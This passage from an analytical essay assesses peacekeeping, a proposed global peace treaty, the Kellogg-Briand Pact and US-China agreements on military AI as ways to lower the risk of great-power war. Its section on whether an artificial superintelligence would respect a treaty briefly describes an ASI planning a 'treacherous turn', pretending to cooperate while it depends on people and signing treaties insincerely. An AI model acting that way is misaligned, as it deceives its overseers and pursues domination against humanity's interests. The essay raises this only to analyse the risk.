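Peacekeepers are least likely to go where a great-power war could start. The Security Council authorises most UN missions, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto one. Fortna's data include no peacekeeping in civil wars inside China or Russia. The latest UN peacekeeping budget covers missions in places such as South Sudan, Lebanon, Cyprus and the Central African Republic, but none in Ukraine, Korea or Taiwan. The UN has a small group of observers in Kashmir, but they did not prevent the fighting there in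 2025.

Diplomats have sometimes found ways around a veto. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union hinted that it might fire rockets at London and Paris. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly created a peacekeeping force. American financial pressure was the main reason Britain and France withdrew, but the UN troops allowed them to say that somebody else was taking over. The force could stay only with Egypt's consent. Egypt told it to leave in May 1967, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later.

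The crisis of October 1973 is probably the best example of peacekeepers reducing the danger of a great-power clash. After Brezhnev suggested sending Soviet troops to Egypt, the Security Council agreed to send a UN force that excluded soldiers from the Council's five permanent members. This gave Soviet leaders a way to have the ceasefire protected without sending their own army. They may never have intended to send it, so we cannot know whether the UN force prevented a war.

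Fortna notes that the UN's Cold War missions in the civil wars in Congo, Lebanon and Cyprus were partly meant to contain fighting that might otherwise have drawn in the great powers. There were too few of these missions to test statistically whether they achieved this, but they suggest that peacekeepers can help when rival powers want to stay out of a war and need a respectable way to do so.

Peacekeepers are much less useful when a great power wants to fight. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, sent unarmed monitors to Ukraine in 2014. They recorded huge numbers of ceasefire violations in the east but could not stop them. Russia invaded in February 2022, and the mission ended the next month after Russia refused to extend it.

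### Where would peace-building reduce the risk of a global war?

None of these studies measures the chance that a local conflict will become a great-power war. Halving the risk that a civil war restarts does not necessarily halve the risk of global war, because most civil wars contribute very little to that risk.

Suppose the world has ten unresolved conflicts. Two of them each have a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of causing a great-power war, and the other eight have a 0.01 per cent chance each. Settling four of the eight would lower the total yearly risk from 0.48 per cent to 0.44 per cent. Making one of the two dangerous conflicts a quarter less likely to escalate would lower it to 0.43 per cent. On these invented figures, a modest improvement in a place like Taiwan would reduce the risk of a global war more than four complete peace settlements elsewhere would.

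The settlements would still save many more lives in most circumstances. Hegre and colleagues estimate that a typical major conflict directly kills about 2,500 people a year, so ending four would save 10,000 lives a year, whatever the risk of a great-power war. If a great-power war would kill 10 million people, the four settlements would also prevent an average of 4,000 deaths a year from such a war, making 14,000 in total. The improvement in the dangerous conflict would prevent 5,000 a year. The two options would save the same number of lives only if a great-power war killed 100 million people.

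The example also treats each conflict's danger as fixed, but quiet conflicts can become dangerous. Few people in 2010 expected American and Russian forces to be operating close together in Syria. If each of the eight smaller conflicts had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming as dangerous as the first two, the average risk from each would nearly double. Settling four of them would then remove almost 0.08 percentage points of risk, more than the improvement in the dangerous conflict would. Great powers also have less reason to veto a peace-building mission if it is proposed before they have taken sides.

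Nobody knows how often quiet conflicts become dangerous in this way. Noah Taylor, a peace researcher at the University of Innsbruck, lists priorities for future research, including which kinds of diplomacy and trust-building would most reduce the risk of great-power war. Taylor explains that progress is slow because it is much harder to judge what a peace project achieved over 30 or 40 years than to count ceasefire violations from month to month, and most projects have to report to their funders within a year.

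For disputes in which great powers would refuse peacekeepers, Taylor suggests unofficial contacts, such as the meetings between American and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. These meetings were cheap and needed no Security Council vote. Scientists at the meetings helped develop ideas for verifying a nuclear test ban, but their governments still had to decide whether to use those ideas.

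## Would a global peace treaty or a narrower agreement reduce the risk?

Mediators and peacekeepers work on one conflict at a time, whereas Draper and Carayannis want governments to renounce war altogether through a proposed Universal Global Peace Treaty. China and the United States have started on much narrower agreements about AI and their armed forces. These seem more likely to help prevent a great-power war because they involve two of the states that could fight one, but neither government can yet check whether the other is complying.

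### What states would promise

A working group of academics and peace workers drafted the treaty. States that joined would promise not to declare or wage war on each other, whether with conventional forces, with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or with AI-enhanced cyberattacks. They would also track deaths from armed conflict, commit to reducing them gradually, and include the treaty in peace education. A state that accused another of breaking the treaty would take its complaint to the UN.

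The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it, the same number as for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Carayannis and Draper count about 36 UN members without armed forces, so nearly all of the first 40 could be countries that were already unable to fight a war.

Governments that accepted an optional protocol would negotiate an end to their civil wars, with a peace commission as arbitrator. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and any weapon based on AGI or ASI. Its main article closely follows the wording of the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspection system.

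Draper suggested launching the treaty alongside a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, expected between 2025 and 2035, when governments might feel more hopeful about cooperation. The precedent was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to ban atomic weapons and put atomic energy under UN control. The Soviet Union opposed it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. In January 2022, physicists in California reported a "burning plasma", the breakthrough Draper had in mind, but it had no visible effect on diplomacy.

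### Why would governments join?

Carayannis and Draper rely on conforming instrumentalism, the theory that governments join treaties partly out of self-interest and partly to stay in good standing with other states. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla developed it in a 2017 study of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war.

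Mantilla found both motives in the two governments' archives. British officials thought that Britain, as "a civilized state", should lead on a major treaty, and this outweighed their doubts about whether some rules were practical. American officials worried about public opinion and hoped to deny the Soviet Union a propaganda victory by ratifying before it did, but the Soviet Union ratified first.

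The Geneva Conventions limit how states fight but leave them free to go to war, so states give up much less by joining them than by renouncing war. Mantilla also found that narrow self-interest dominated when officials discussed the most demanding rules. The study explains why states joined, not whether they later complied.

More recent weapons treaties suggest that states' wish for good standing has limits. More than 90 states have signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty. These democracies had reputations to protect, but they wanted the freedom to use mines once they feared an attack.

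### Would the treaty remove flashpoints?

Since 1945 the UN Charter has barred members from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Draper considers the Charter a workaround that permits armed conflict under other names, and wants a treaty that stands more clearly for peace. But governments that start wars usually claim to be defending themselves. India called its strikes of May 2025 a response to terrorism, and Pakistan called its own a response to India's. Both had promised in 1972 to settle their differences peacefully. If they made another promise, they would still disagree about who owns Kashmir and who attacked first.

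The treaty fits Taiwan even less well. Chinese leaders regard the island as part of China, so they could ratify a ban on war between states and still claim the right to attack it. The optional protocol would help only if China accepted it and let an outside commission arbitrate, which is very unlikely. Taiwan's government might refuse too, since taking part could imply that the dispute was internal to China.

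In civil wars, the protocol would bind the government but not the rebels. Draper admits that the strategy "cannot cope with non-state actors".

A rival proposal covers only civil wars. Mark Freeman, the founder of the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), began work in 2015 on a treaty to support peace negotiations, according to IFIT's *Welcome to the Peace Treaty Initiative*. The latest draft, IFIT's *Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration of Conflict Prevention and Resolution* (2026), would use incentives to make negotiation and mediation the preferred way to prevent or end civil wars. Governments could join without renouncing war against each other, which should make the treaty easier to accept, but it would do nothing directly about Korea or NATO's border with Russia.

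### Would it reduce the fear of a first strike?

Carayannis and Draper hope that states would show peaceful intentions by joining the treaty, giving nuclear powers less reason to attack a rival close to building an ASI. But a government that planned to dominate the world could also sign. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and that 90 per cent of peaceful governments and 80 per cent of hostile ones would sign. A signature would raise the chance that the rival is peaceful from 50 to only 53 per cent.

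A rival's decision to join a more demanding treaty would be stronger evidence that it is peaceful. If members had to admit inspectors to their data centres, perhaps 60 per cent of peaceful governments would join but only 10 per cent of hostile ones. If a rival joined, the chance that it is peaceful would then rise to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a treaty that is easy to sign gives little reassurance.

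The peace treaty would also let ASI research continue. The separate convention bans only ASI weapons, and a system that can design medicines might also be able to design weapons. The agreements would therefore not remove a government's fear of what its rival could do in five years.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers a draft treaty that would stop the development of ASI. The preamble says the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Such a treaty would deal more directly with the cause of a preventive war, but it would require far more of governments.

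### Would an ASI respect the treaty?

Carayannis and Draper claim that the treaty is probably the only social measure that could persuade an ASI not to fight for world domination, even if its makers had ordered it to.

One argument for a global peace treaty starts from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. An ASI with this goal would look for evidence of what people want, and a widely supported treaty would be such evidence, so the ASI might resist politicians who ordered it to attack. An ASI that saw itself as a member of the international community might also keep to the treaty to avoid becoming an outcast.

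The argument works only if the ASI already cares about people's wishes or their approval. Carayannis and Draper accept that an ASI need not share human values, and they see little hope for much of humanity if it regards world politics purely as a struggle for power. A treaty does not solve the hardest part of the problem, which is giving an ASI the right values.

An ASI that cared deeply about human wishes would hardly need a treaty to learn that most people dislike war, and an ASI indifferent to those wishes would have no reason to obey it. The treaty could matter to an ASI that wanted to follow human wishes but was unsure how much people valued peace compared with their own country's victory. But that ASI would also know whether governments had kept fighting after signing, and if they had, it might conclude that they valued victory more.

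Carayannis and Draper use Iceland, which has no army, as an example of a state that has fully accepted peace. They argue that an ASI with Iceland's outlook would tend to refuse orders to wage war. But Iceland depends on its NATO allies for defence, and the countries closest to building an ASI view military power very differently from Iceland.

States need trade and allies, so the fear of becoming outcasts restrains them. A young ASI that still depended on people for electricity and chips might behave well for a similar reason. But an ASI planning a treacherous turn would also pretend to cooperate during this period. Carayannis and Draper suggest offering a young ASI the chance to sign the treaty as a mark of goodwill. A hostile ASI would sign as readily as a friendly one, so an ASI's signature would be even weaker evidence of its intentions than a government's.

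They do not show that the treaty is the only social measure that could work. They mention other researchers' proposals for a global ban on ASI, a UN treaty requiring any ASI to be benevolent, and a network of AI systems that police each other. A ban that worked would be safer than a peace treaty because nobody would have to persuade an ASI of anything.

The treaty might be worth the effort even if it had only a tiny chance of influencing an ASI, because it would cost little compared with a war. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it also applies to many other inexpensive gestures. The treaty would also do harm if governments relied on it instead of testing their AI systems.

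### Enforcement and absent powers

Carayannis and Draper say the UN could enforce the treaty under Article 2 of its Charter. That article sets out the principles members must follow, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Any of the great powers can veto those measures. Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, one day after the invasion began.

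The peace campaign A Future Without War argues in *Treaty Enforcement* that earlier treaties failed because they relied on voluntary compliance and because some states stayed outside them, so a state that broke a treaty could turn to those outsiders for support. A peace treaty with 40 members, none of them a great power, would have both weaknesses.

AFWW's one exception is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. The Universal Global Peace Treaty has no comparable penalty for staying out. Carayannis and Draper hope that governments would compete for the prestige of leading it, but no nuclear power has sought prestige by joining the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

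### The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928

States have already tried a general treaty against war. Fifteen of them, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in August 1928, and more than 60 had joined by 1939. They renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but the pact had no means of enforcement. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

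In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that after the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a conqueror could still hold land by force, but other states would no longer treat it as the owner. Before the pact, a state could lawfully go to war over an unpaid debt and keep the land it won. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, cited the pact when he refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, and the League of Nations took the same position.

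Hathaway and Shapiro count about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years after 1948. The average state's risk of losing territory to conquest fell from 1.33 to 0.17 per cent a year, or from about once in 75 years to once in 590.

Fearon's model shows how a refusal to recognise conquests could discourage war. In the first example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a territory worth 1 and expected damage of 0.1, so war was worth 0.5. Suppose nobody would recognise A's conquest, and the territory would be worth only 0.7 to A because foreign companies would not invest there. War would then be worth 0.32 to A, so A would accept a smaller share in a peaceful settlement.

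Other explanations are possible because the large fall in conquest came after the Second World War, when the world also had nuclear weapons, the UN Charter and a dominant United States. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the victors reversed most of the conquests made after 1928, which suggests the victors had come to see such conquests as illegitimate. But the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states until 1991. In a 2020 study, the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, while attempts to seize small areas had continued. A crisis in Kashmir or the South China Sea might begin with a small seizure.

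In October 2022, 143 UN members voted to reject Russia's claimed annexation of four Ukrainian regions, but Russia has kept fighting for them. Refusing to recognize conquest makes it less valuable, but some leaders will attempt it anyway.

If Hathaway and Shapiro are right, a promise without enforcement can change behaviour over several decades, with help from powerful states. This is encouraging for Carayannis and Draper, but the UN Charter already contains the same rule, so repeating it would add less. A change that takes decades might also come too late to affect the first ASI.

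### What has become of the proposal?

There is little public evidence of work on the Universal Global Peace Treaty since 2022, and no government appears to have sponsored it. Slides dated November 2024 from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, an American engineering college, summarise Draper and Carayannis (2021), *Optimizing Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, so at least a few people were still discussing the idea. Work may also have continued in private.

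Another campaign group, Project Enduring Peace, took a petition for a global peace treaty to a UN meeting in New York in March 2025 (Wexler, 2025, *PEP Takes Global Peace Message to UN Disarmament Talks*). The meeting was for members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so the governments with the largest arsenals did not take part.

### Narrower agreements

China and the United States have discussed agreements that would leave their disputes unsettled but might prevent an accident or a machine's decision from starting a war. Most of them are difficult to verify:

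| Measure | What governments would have to do | What the other side could check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Report serious incidents and answer calls | Whether the other side calls and answers | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Human control of nuclear use | Leave the decision to people | Very little | Agreed in November 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military action | Have a person decide | Very little | Agreed in November 2026, according to an American minister |
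| Red lines for AI and nuclear command systems | Forbid AI to attack these systems without a human order | Perhaps that an attack took place, but not who or what ordered it | Proposed by experts |
| Limits on military AI | Restrict or disclose models and computing power | Possibly computing power | At the research stage |

### Hotlines

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

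*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares these steps to Cold War confidence-building measures. Such measures are voluntary and make rivals easier to understand, but they do not limit weapons. The new channel has no verification or enforcement and will not change which country leads in AI.

A hotline between China and the United States could prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose a Chinese defensive program reacted automatically to suspicious activity and disrupted an American military network. American officials might have only minutes to decide whether China had attacked them. Chinese officials could call to say that the disruption was an accident, or that they were still investigating.

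A hotline helps only if officials answer it, however. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The China scholar Carla Freeman explains that Chinese officials avoid contact until their leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites these doubts about the existing military hotline. An AI channel that depended on the same officials would have the same problem.

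The American side would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack could blame its software. Human errors are easier to explain. In 2022 Britain could accept Russia's account of the missile over the Black Sea as a fault unlikely to recur. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that a government may be unable to explain why an AI system failed or guarantee that it will not fail again. Detailed records of the system's actions would help, but sharing them might reveal how to defeat it.

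### Human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) argued that Trump and Xi should work out how to implement and verify this, and bring in other nuclear powers. Britain and France had already made similar statements.

Trump and Xi have since widened the principle but have published no details of how to verify compliance. After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese government said that AI must stay under human control. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

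The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

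As Bessent described it, the understanding would not have prevented the planned boarding of a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's false report, because people made every decision. It also might not cover an unmanned boat that fired on a drone, because that may not count as major military action.

Inspectors would also find it hard to check how much control a person has. They might confirm that an officer has to press a button before a missile launches, but not whether the officer has enough time and information to refuse. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow disobedience like Petrov's in 1983.

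### Red lines for nuclear command systems

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more precise proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted both governments to forbid AI from independently attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons.

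Jiang also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different amounts of automation. American and Chinese experts from the dialogue that included Sisson and Jiang agreed to write parallel lists of definitions. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

AsiaOne reported that month that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Negotiators would also face a practical obstacle because the foreign ministry's arms-control department is responsible for AI in China, while the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work in the United States.

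These red lines are hard to verify, but they may be easier to keep than a general ban on ASI weapons. Neither government wants its own software to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep people in charge whatever the other does. A ban on ASI weapons, however, gives states a reason to cheat, because one that cheated while its rivals complied might gain a decisive advantage. The red lines would become harder to keep if commanders believed that waiting for a human decision would lose them a war.

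### Arms control for military AI

A binding limit on military AI would need better ways to verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 treaty between the Soviet Union and the United States that banned medium-range missiles. The treaty prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously in a war.

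Software is also easier to hide than missiles. Private companies develop much of it, and the same model can serve civilian and military users. Fujimoto and Benz note that a similar mix of private laboratories and peaceful uses has kept governments from agreeing on inspections for biological weapons. They think military AI will probably be harder still, partly because it changes so fast. Even good verification does not guarantee a lasting agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

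Some critics object that inspections can make a country less safe, because an inspector who learns enough about a targeting system to confirm that it obeys the rules may also learn how to fool it. Others argue that arms control cannot change the conflicts of interest that cause wars, or that it can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, which is easier to measure than a model's intentions. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but this is still a hypothesis. A limit on this computing power might restrict the training of large models for planning and intelligence. It would do much less to restrict the software that guides a drone to its target, because that software can run on a small chip inside the drone.
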